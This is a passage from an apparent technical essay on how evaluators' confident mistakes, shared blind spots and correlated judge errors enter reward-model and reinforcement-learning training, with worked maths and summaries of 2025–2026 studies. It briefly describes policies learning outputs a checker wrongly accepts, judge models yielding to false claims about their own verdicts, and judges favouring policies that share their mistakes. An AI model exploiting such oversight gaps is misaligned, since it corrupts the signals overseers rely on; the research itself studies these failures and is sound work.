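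More recent results are mixed. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's guidance on the student's own answers. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, could still improve, but they generally did worse than students trained on a diverse mixture. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), however, found that leaving hard examples out of supervised training made a model for images and text more accurate on unfamiliar data. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the training set but caused much larger parameter updates than easy or medium ones.

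None of these experiments had a systematic error that the model could learn instead of the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added that difficulty in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one method, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. They then applied the probe to math solutions, some of which had a distracting feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

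They also tested methods that use no labels and methods that combine the two approaches. Performance fell most for the most conspicuous distractions, and no method handled them reliably. Another test mixed math problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, to see whether a method would give high confidence only to the math. None did so reliably. A model may therefore follow some feature other than truth when it applies what it learned from easy cases to hard ones, and it may not give a low score where no correct answer exists.

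Bowkis and colleagues also point out that to check whether skill at an easy-to-supervise task carries over to a hard one, a developer must evaluate performance on the hard task. But the developer excluded the hard items because it couldn't evaluate them. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their hard questions come with answers.

### Learned trust and soft weights

One response to these problems is to choose more accurately what to exclude. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had a small teacher model label data for a larger student model, and trained a separate network to predict which labels were correct. The network uses the teacher's internal activations instead of its stated confidence, which can be high for fluent wrong answers. The researchers then trained the student on only the highest-scoring labels.

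In one test, the teacher could solve only about 4% of the problems in AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest. The student started at 10.9% and reached 19.6% after training on the teacher's unfiltered labels, 20.7% after filtering by the teacher's own confidence, 22.0% after filtering by the trust function, and 22.9% with correct labels. On chess puzzles, the largest student did better with trusted labels (44.1%) than with the official solutions (39.9%). Like the rejector in learning to defer, a trust function can flag errors that the judge's own confidence misses, if it is trained on known answers from a similar task.

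Excluding flagged items can also tilt training toward easier examples, as the trust function did on the chess puzzles. To isolate that effect, Uzunoğlu and colleagues picked puzzles at random but with the same mix of difficulty. The easier mix alone helped a small student, but the largest student scored 35.9%, slightly below the 38.1% it reached with ordinary random selection. The trust function's other effects, including cleaner labels, more than made up for this.

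Uzunoğlu and colleagues also measured how much data a strict standard would cost. For a chosen trust threshold, let *r* be the observed share of wrong labels among *n* test items that pass it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share is no higher than

$$r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 test items and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 5.5 percentage points, so a developer who wants at most 10% wrong labels needs an observed error rate of about 4.5% or less. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues set a 10% limit in their demonstration, the threshold kept only 16.1% of the data.

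The method worked less well when transferred to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also requires access to the judge's activations, which a developer has for a judge model but not for a human annotator.

Another option is to keep doubtful judgments but give them less weight. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a training method that has no answer key. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common result. If that result is wrong, training makes it even more common. Liao and colleagues added a verifier, a language model that turns each solution into a short program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. An answer that passes counts as ω votes, and any other answer counts as one.

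Suppose six solutions reach the correct answer but the verifier fails to confirm any of them, while one wrong solution passes by mistake. A hard filter that counts only verified solutions will choose the wrong answer. If each verified solution instead counts as five votes (ω = 5) and each unverified one as a single vote, the correct answer wins by six votes to five. With the same weights, if six unverified solutions share a wrong answer and two verified ones are correct, the correct answer wins by ten votes to six, although it would lose a plain majority vote.

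The weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On the 2024 AIME problems, one small math model rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Other gains, such as a rise from 73.0% to 74.6% on an easier benchmark, were small compared with the variation between runs. Gupta and Joshi note that only 25–39% of the answers the verifier passed were correct, and that using the same verifier as a hard filter made results worse. If 10% of all answers are correct and 25% of those that pass are, a pass is still useful evidence that an answer is correct, but it is far too weak to justify discarding the answers that fail.

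Liao and colleagues weighted votes about a single problem, and whether the idea carries over to weighting items in a training set depends on how accurate the flagged labels are. In the 1,000-item example, half of the 200 flagged labels are wrong. If the only verdicts are "valid" and "invalid", these labels contain no information, so excluding them loses only coverage. At a weight of 0.2, they would contribute the equivalent of 20 right labels and 20 wrong ones. If only 30% were wrong, there would be 140 right labels and 60 wrong ones, and excluding them would discard a useful signal. It therefore makes sense to give low weights to labels from partly competent evaluators and to exclude labels from those who are guessing. Either way, the 60 unflagged wrong labels in the blind spot enter training at full weight.

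A developer can also buy correct labels for some of the doubtful items. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training on majority votes collapsed unless the researchers bought correct labels for a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems. Buying them for a random 20% did not prevent the collapse. A developer can therefore use good flags both to exclude doubtful labels and to decide which items to spend a limited labeling budget on.

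## How a confidently wrong label enters training

According to premise 2, the policy learns from unflagged wrong labels, such as the 60 in the 1,000-item example, as if they were correct. This matters only if evaluators make confident mistakes reasonably often and developers' label checks miss them.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

An evaluator who doubts an answer can look into it, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people often became more confident in a wrong answer after doing so. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an artificial language.

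For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and moved the slider again. The researchers had told them that GPT-4's answers were correct most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Participants then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

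Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. They ended up right on 73–74% of questions, while always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the list did not make them more accurate. Experts who reviewed the lists for the twelve wrong answers judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to point a nonexpert in a useful direction.

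In their explanations, many participants treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as evidence for it. One wrongly concluded that the AI must be correct after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

This reasoning isn't foolish in itself. Suppose an evaluator gives an answer a 75% chance of being right. Her search never turns up a contradiction when the answer is right, and turns one up 40% of the time when it is wrong. If she finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

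$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 0.83.$$

She should be more confident after the search. But when the answer is wrong and the search missed the error, she has gone from 75% to 83% sure of a mistake. Under Chow's rule with a deferral penalty of 0.2, she defers when her confidence is below 80%, so she would have deferred before the search and now she judges. The item has moved from a gap she recognized into her blind spot. A weaker search should raise her confidence less. If it exposes only one wrong answer in ten, she should be 77% confident afterwards, but if she overrates her research, her confidence will rise well past that.

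Lack of effort is not a good explanation for the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that participants earned $17.50 per question, and 39 of them could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Confidence in wrong answers rose in that group too. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten outscored all 106 main participants. Ten people is a small group, but the difference in spread is what one would expect if reading GPT-4's answer pulled people toward both its accuracy and its particular mistakes.

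Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model beat both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model, and conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. One explanation is that people answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This works as long as people know some things that the model doesn't. As the model improves, people know fewer such things, and an evaluator who defers to it on everything else will approve its remaining mistakes.

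These participants were laypeople answering two-choice questions, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or easier material. Many of the final estimates were also well short of certainty. But a labeling form that records only the chosen option would leave out that doubt, so a mildly confident mistake would look the same as a firm one.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

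Asking annotators to explain each choice may not reveal their mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a mistaken annotator will struggle to defend a choice. It borrows a method from psychology called *choice blindness*, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and watches whether they notice. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and 87% of the swaps went unnoticed.

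Wu asked 50 online annotators to compare pairs of AI responses, 20 pairs each. After some choices, annotators saw a single response labeled as the one they had picked and were asked to justify the choice. On four trials per person, it was actually the response they had rejected. Annotators objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Their justifications for swapped responses were about as long as the others and took about as long to write.

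In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The annotator chose a response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which describes Lucifer itself as a planet, and the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swap came after the annotator had chosen, so the experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong. Some justifications also described the response the annotator had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, several of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed something odd and kept quiet. Still, the study shows that an annotator can write a fluent defense of a judgment she did not make, so a developer can't treat a good justification as proof of a sound judgment.

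Judge models are not an easy substitute. Wu had fifteen of them choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some models did well only because they could reread their first explanation in the conversation. When the first turn contained only the verdict, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others caught nearly every false claim with or without the explanation. When Wu reported the choice correctly but added that the other response was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

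### Mistakes in the answer key

Using a checking program avoids these human weaknesses during judging, but someone still has to write the reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, who worked out the solutions themselves. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several more problems than it really had. When the researchers went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

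Some of the best available judges made these errors without noticing, and the researchers found them because a strong model disagreed and someone took the disagreement seriously. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed up such disagreements on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists audited questions from six benchmarks. For four of these, they looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had seemingly failed on every attempt. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grading program, the question or the reference answer, and only four to the model. On one of these three, a set of undergraduate problems, a faulty question or answer caused 18 of the 22 apparent failures.

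The audits don't show how often answer keys are wrong overall, because the physicists looked mostly at cases where the model and the key disagreed. They would also have missed any case where the model made the same mistake as the key, because such an answer counts as correct and nobody has a reason to check it.

Both studies concerned tests, but we can use the GRPO formula to trace the effects of a wrong key in training data. Suppose the key contains an expert's mistake and the policy writes eight answers. If all eight are correct, they all fail, every advantage is zero, and the prompt has no direct effect. If one repeats the expert's mistake, only that answer passes. The mean reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven correct ones about −0.38. A wrong key therefore does harm when the policy sometimes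 makes the expert's mistake, and the push toward that mistake is especially strong while it is still rare in the policy's answers.

### What the filters look for

Developers usually filter labels before training on them. Suppose an annotator compares two proofs of the same theorem. Proof A is valid but untidy, and proof B is neat but has a gap in one step. She doesn't notice the gap and votes for B without hesitation.

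Many developers first discard items on which annotators disagree. For its preference data set, *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of the samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. If five people judge the two proofs and two of them see the gap, the votes split and this filter may drop the item. If nobody sees the gap, the vote is unanimous and the item stays. Agreement filters are therefore good at removing mistakes that some annotators avoid, but they keep mistakes that everyone makes.

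The number of wrong labels that survive depends on how often the judges are wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for judge models on comparisons with known answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

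To see what this does to a filter, take two judges who each err on 8% of two-way comparisons, with errors correlated at 0.56. The chance that both are wrong about an item is

$$0.08^2 + 0.56 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 4.8\%,$$

compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Dropping every item on which they disagree removes about 6.5% of the data and leaves an error rate of 5.1%. With independent errors, the same filter would have brought the rate down to 0.75%. The filter is still worth having, since 5.1% is better than 8%. But every remaining wrong label now has the support of both judges, and a developer who assumes independence will believe the labels are about seven times as accurate as they are.

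An agreement filter can also reduce systematic errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used agreement between two reward models to decide which preference labels to keep and which to reverse, then compared the results with fresh human judgments. The pair matched people more often than older reward models did, and the paper concluded that the filter reduced systematic bias. This is plausible where two checkers have different biases. But the test used human judgments as the standard, so it could not have revealed a mistake that people also make.

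The annotator who preferred proof B would also pass the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend if she missed the gap every time she read the proof.

### Test questions with known answers

A developer can check annotators against the truth, instead of against each other, by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out how to use these questions to decide who earns a bonus. They concluded that the questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items, so annotators can't give them special treatment.

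One version of their model gives the chance that an annotator votes for response A as

$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \theta\, p^* + \frac{1-\theta}{2},$$

where *p*\* is the chance that a fully committed annotator prefers A, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures commitment. An annotator with θ = 0 votes at random, and one with θ = 1 follows *p*\*. The test questions estimate θ. This is a sensible design for the problem that Liu and colleagues set out to solve, which is careless or dishonest labeling. But the formula has no term for a committed annotator who is reliably wrong about one kind of item.

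The annotator who preferred the flawed proof would probably do well on such a test. The evaluator in the 1,000-item example correctly labels 95% of the items she understands, so she would score about 95% on questions with clear answers, and the developer would have good reason to trust her. The developer would then train on all her labels, including those for the class she misunderstands, where 60% are wrong.

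The developer could add difficult proofs to the test questions. This would catch her if the developer already suspected that kind of item and had someone who knew the right answers. If that person shares her mistake, an annotator who spots the gap in proof B fails the question and may lose the bonus, while everyone who misses the gap passes. Chandra and colleagues found errors in specialists' own solutions, which suggests that this is a real possibility for difficult material. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate which errors judges share, but this method has the same limit.

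### The push from one label

The vote for proof B has now passed every check. Training on it moves the difference between the two proofs' scores in proportion to the label minus the reward model's prediction, the same rule that made a tie less harmful than a mistaken vote. The rule comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of turning scores into choices. If *d* is the score of A minus the score of B, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

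$$p = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

When *d* is 0, *p* is one half, and as *d* grows, *p* approaches 1. As before, the label *y* is 1 for a vote for A, 0 for a vote for B and 0.5 for a tie. The training loss, which is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the vote that the evaluator cast, is

$$L = -\,y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

Training changes *d* in whichever direction reduces the loss, at a rate given by the loss's derivative, or gradient. The derivative of *p* with respect to *d* is *p*(1 − *p*), so

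$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -\,y(1-p) + (1-y)\,p = p - y.$$

The gradient is the difference between the reward model's prediction and the label. Training raises A's score relative to B's when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. The formula has no term for how the evaluator reached her verdict or whether she was right.

Suppose the reward model already correctly favors proof A, with *p* = 0.7. The last column of the table shows the new probability if training changes *d* by a tenth of the gradient.

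| What the evaluator does | *y* | Gradient, *p* − *y* | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A (correct) | 1 | −0.3 | 0.706 |
| Flags the item, which the developer omits | none | 0 | 0.700 |
| Records a tie | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.696 |
| Votes for B (confidently wrong) | 0 | +0.7 | 0.685 |

A confident mistake can push the reward model the wrong way more than twice as hard as a correct label pushes it the right way, because the training update is larger the further a label is from the model's prediction. The imbalance grows as the reward model improves. When the model gives the better response a 0.95 probability of being preferred, a wrong label pushes with a strength of 0.95 and a correct one with 0.05, so it takes nineteen correct labels to offset one mistake.

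### When confidence adds weight

Some developers might weight labels by the evaluator's confidence, so that doubtful judgments count for less. This helps if confidence tracks accuracy, but it makes the problem worse for the two proofs. Suppose another annotator notices that something is wrong with proof B, can't quite say what, and votes for A with 60% confidence. The annotator who missed the gap votes for B with 95% confidence. If the developer multiplies each push by the stated confidence, the correct vote has a strength of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the wrong one 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67. The weighting increases the wrong vote's push from 2.3 to 3.7 times that of the correct vote.

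Using the confidence itself as the label has a similar problem. The hesitant annotator's label becomes *y* = 0.6, so the gradient is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, and her correct vote slightly lowers the reward model's estimate for A. The confident annotator's label becomes *y* = 0.05, which gives a gradient of +0.65.

Across a whole data set, weighting labels by confidence acts like a milder form of exclusion. In the 1,000-item example, giving the flagged labels a weight of 0.2 cuts the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 19.5% to 13.7%, but raises the blind spot's share of that wrong weight from 31% to 52%.

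### From one comparison to a rule

The gradient does not simply adjust the scores of these two proofs. It changes the reward model's parameters, and so the scores of other outputs that resemble them. Nothing in the label says why B should win. If B is the neater proof, one easy way for training to fit the vote is to make neatness count for more. (Among the two reporters that Christiano and colleagues describe, the human simulator is likewise the one that would fit this label.)

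*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied how slight preferences in labels relate to what reward models learn. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, annotators chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one response had it, and the response with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. The researchers then rewrote responses to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible, and compared the choices of reward models trained on that training set with the majority verdict of three people.

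On jargon, where the labels were only slightly skewed, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. On list formatting they disagreed on only about 15%, because people liked lists too. Across the study's five features, the average correlation with a feature was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's choices. These correlations suggest that a reward model can turn a mild tendency in its labels into a stronger rule than the annotators would endorse. They do not prove that the labels caused the models' preferences, some of which may come from earlier training.

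Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected this by adding comparisons that marked the response with the exaggerated feature as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. They knew which five features to target, so the method applies to biases that someone has already recognized.

### How much a single label matters

A critic can accept all of this and reply that one label has little effect. In the table above, the confident mistake lowered the reward model's estimate from 0.700 to 0.685, and a few correct labels on similar proofs would restore it.

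Wu's experiments on reward models partly support the reply. He trained two models on about 160,000 human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random, and measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved when he reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Reversing 10% for the smaller model lowered its accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points.

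The damage depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing 30% of the labels on the pairs with the clearest difference left most of the signal intact, and the smaller model disagreed with an uncorrupted one on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the same number on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and disagreement rose to 40%. Evaluators are also most likely to misjudge the closest pairs, so random reversals may understate the damage from real mistakes.

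The harm from confident mistakes depends less on how many there are than on whether they fall on the same kind of item and point the same way. Suppose ten comparisons look alike to the reward model, A is really better in all of them, and evaluators get three wrong. When the model's estimated probability that A is better, *p*, is 0.7, the seven correct labels push it up with a total strength of 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, and the three wrong ones push it down with 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the estimate settles there. The reward model is less sure than it should be, but it still ranks the better response first. If evaluators get six of the ten wrong, the estimate settles at 0.4 and the reward model ranks the worse response first, however many more labels of the same kind the developer collects. In the 1,000-item example, the evaluator got 60% wrong in the class of items she wrongly believed she understood, although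 her error rate over all 1,000 items was below 20%.

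## Which evaluator errors average out

Critics of the argument hold that errors average out. They think training with an evaluator who is right more often than wrong still moves the policy in the right direction, and that her mistakes only slow its learning. If so, flagging the wrong labels would add little, and unrecognized errors are hardly worse than recognized ones.

The reply is at its strongest when errors are random, because it then has a simple mathematical basis.

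### What random errors do to the reward

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the reward the checker actually gives. Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability *a* (its false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability *b* (its false-negative rate). A wrong answer then earns *a* on average, and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. One formula covers both:

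$$E[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^* = a + J\,r^*.$$

Youden's index, *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, is the average reward of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so *J* is 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which removes the constant *a* and leaves only this difference. *J* is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

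Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this gap drives training. If *p* is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a prompt, then in their simplified model of GRPO

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the policy gives some right answers and some wrong ones, every factor except *J* is positive. Wrong answers therefore become rarer if *J* is positive and more common if it is negative, and if *J* is zero the policy drifts. While *J* stays positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

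The slowdown can be large. Suppose half of the policy's answers are wrong and the checker misjudges 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then *J* is 0.2, and the policy improves one-fifth as fast as it would with a perfect checker. Late in training, doubling the training time cuts the policy's error rate to about a quarter if the checker is perfect, but only to about half if the checker has any false negatives.

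The result depends on two assumptions besides randomness. The policy must sometimes give a correct answer, since training can't amplify answers that never appear. The error rates must also stay fixed, but they will change if the policy learns to produce outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs while reversing some of the checker's verdicts. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two passes through the data, so slower learning meant a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that, with *J* at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without added errors.

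In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of them, so that wrong answers passed and right ones failed. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which makes *J* zero, training failed.

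Other models tolerated less error. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. *J* was still 0.4 at that rate, so the formula predicts only slower learning.

A follow-up experiment by Lv and colleagues also suggests that the Qwen model needed little information from its rewards. They stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to". The model peaked at 70.2%, then its solutions grew so long that they were cut off before the final answer. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason, and that training mostly brought the ability out.

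Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which purely random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the explanation, but the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. If a model can improve this much when its rewards contain no information, its tolerance for wrong rewards is weak evidence of what happens when a policy has to learn something new from an evaluator.

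Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a more careful test on short Python problems. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model several times at each error rate and scored it with correct tests. Without added errors, it passed 89.0% of the tests late in training. When they reversed the verdicts for whole groups of answers, its average score fell by at most one percentage point at error rates up to 20%, by two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the 95% interval at an error rate of 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

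Errors also did less harm when they hit whole groups of programs than when they hit individual programs. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the model's best score averaged 0.891 in the first case and 0.864 in the second, compared with 0.900 without errors. Plesner and colleagues show why errors in whole groups are mild. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its negative, so with an error rate of *p* the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the true one. At 10%, the policy still gets 80% of the correct push on average. Errors in individual answers can also create a push where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker mistakenly passes only one, training pushes the policy toward that answer, whereas passing all eight has no direct effect.

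Plesner and colleagues point out that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots, because they drew new random errors each time a problem came up again. Suppose each problem comes up ten times in training and 20% of verdicts are wrong. With new errors each time, the policy gets about eight right verdicts and two wrong ones on every problem. If the checker has a blind spot, it may judge 80% of the problems correctly all ten times and the other 20% wrongly all ten times. The overall error rate is the same, but on a fifth of the problems the policy never receives a correct verdict.

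They also replaced the tests with judge models, whose errors are less tidy. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 0.704. The untrained policy had scored 0.487, so the weaker judge produced about half of the possible gain. These are single runs, and the experiment does not show whether the number of errors or their pattern made the difference.

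### When the majority is wrong

Voting shows most clearly what randomness contributes. Suppose five people vote on whether a proof is valid, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.16.$$

Voting nearly halves the error rate, and a larger panel would bring it closer to zero. This is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785).

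Suppose the five people learned the same false rule about one kind of proof, and each is wrong about such proofs 70% of the time. Swapping 0.3 and 0.7 in the formula shows that the majority is wrong 84% of the time. On these proofs, a vote is less reliable than asking one person, and adding voters makes it even less reliable.

An average error rate can hide the difference. If each voter is wrong about 10% of ordinary proofs and 70% of difficult ones, and a third of the proofs are difficult, each voter is wrong 30% of the time overall, as in the first example. But the majority of five is wrong 28% of the time instead of 16%. A panel of a hundred would get almost every ordinary proof right and almost every difficult one wrong, so its error rate would be about 33%, higher than a single voter's.

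If the voters knew which third of the proofs were difficult for them, they could flag those, and five of them voting on the rest would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Recognizing which proofs are difficult would therefore help far more than adding voters.

An average Youden's index can hide the same problem. Suppose the voters in this example are equally likely to misjudge valid and invalid proofs. A single voter's *J* is then 0.8 on ordinary proofs and −0.4 on difficult ones, and the average of 0.4 looks healthy. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the *J* for that prompt determines the direction of the update. On the difficult proofs *J* is negative, so the updates make wrong answers more common.

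In the 1,000-item example, if the two error rates are equal within each class, *J* is 0.9 on the items the evaluator understands and −0.2 on the class she misunderstands. Its average over the 800 items that remain after exclusion is 0.76. A developer who knew only that average would expect training to go well.

The critic therefore has to argue that what the policy learns from other items corrects the wrong updates on one class of items, since all prompts change the same parameters. This claim is about generalization, so averaging can't establish it.

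### How often judges share their mistakes

Judge models are often wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their majority verdict as correct. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

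Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

With *k* = 9 judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The result was similar on two other language datasets and on choosing the better of two answers. Methods that give more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

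All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. About half of the wrong verdicts on those 51 pairs were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

Kohli estimates that only about 7% of the gap arises because the judges found the same pairs hard, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed. A stronger objection to treating the shared errors as blind spots is that a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most, and a judge who departs from the majority of a hundred people may have a different but reasonable reading. But the same correlation appears on tasks with clearer answers, so differences in reading don't fully explain it.

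Hossain and colleagues, who measured correlated errors in three leading models, also tested ten open-weight judges and found them equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Because correct verdicts are correlated too, a unanimous vote of all ten is only as strong as agreement among 3.51 independent judges. Training two copies of the same Qwen judge from different random starting points helped little, since their errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

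Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the problem grows with capability. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes were independent. A simple version of the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

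where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree in this sense and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models would. If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this to take account of which wrong answer each model chose and how probable it considered each option. By their measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

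They also found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after correcting for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model got 41%. In training, a judge like this would be most lenient toward a policy that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

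### Wrong labels that match the policy's mistakes

The experiments with reversed rewards didn't test this kind of error. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested it in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in that study, averaged over five sets of math problems, fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

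A wrong label, like an expert's mistake in an answer key, does harm when the policy sometimes makes the same mistake. A wrong number picked at random would match almost none of the policy's answers.

Wrong labels of this kind also made the trained model less likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, so the model had lost ability. Correcting the rewards for a known error rate, which helps with random errors, failed even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate. Only rechecking the labels worked. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the labels they had meant to be wrong were correct, because the original answer keys were incomplete or the checking program had failed. Other experiments with deliberately wrong labels may have the same flaw and so understate the damage.

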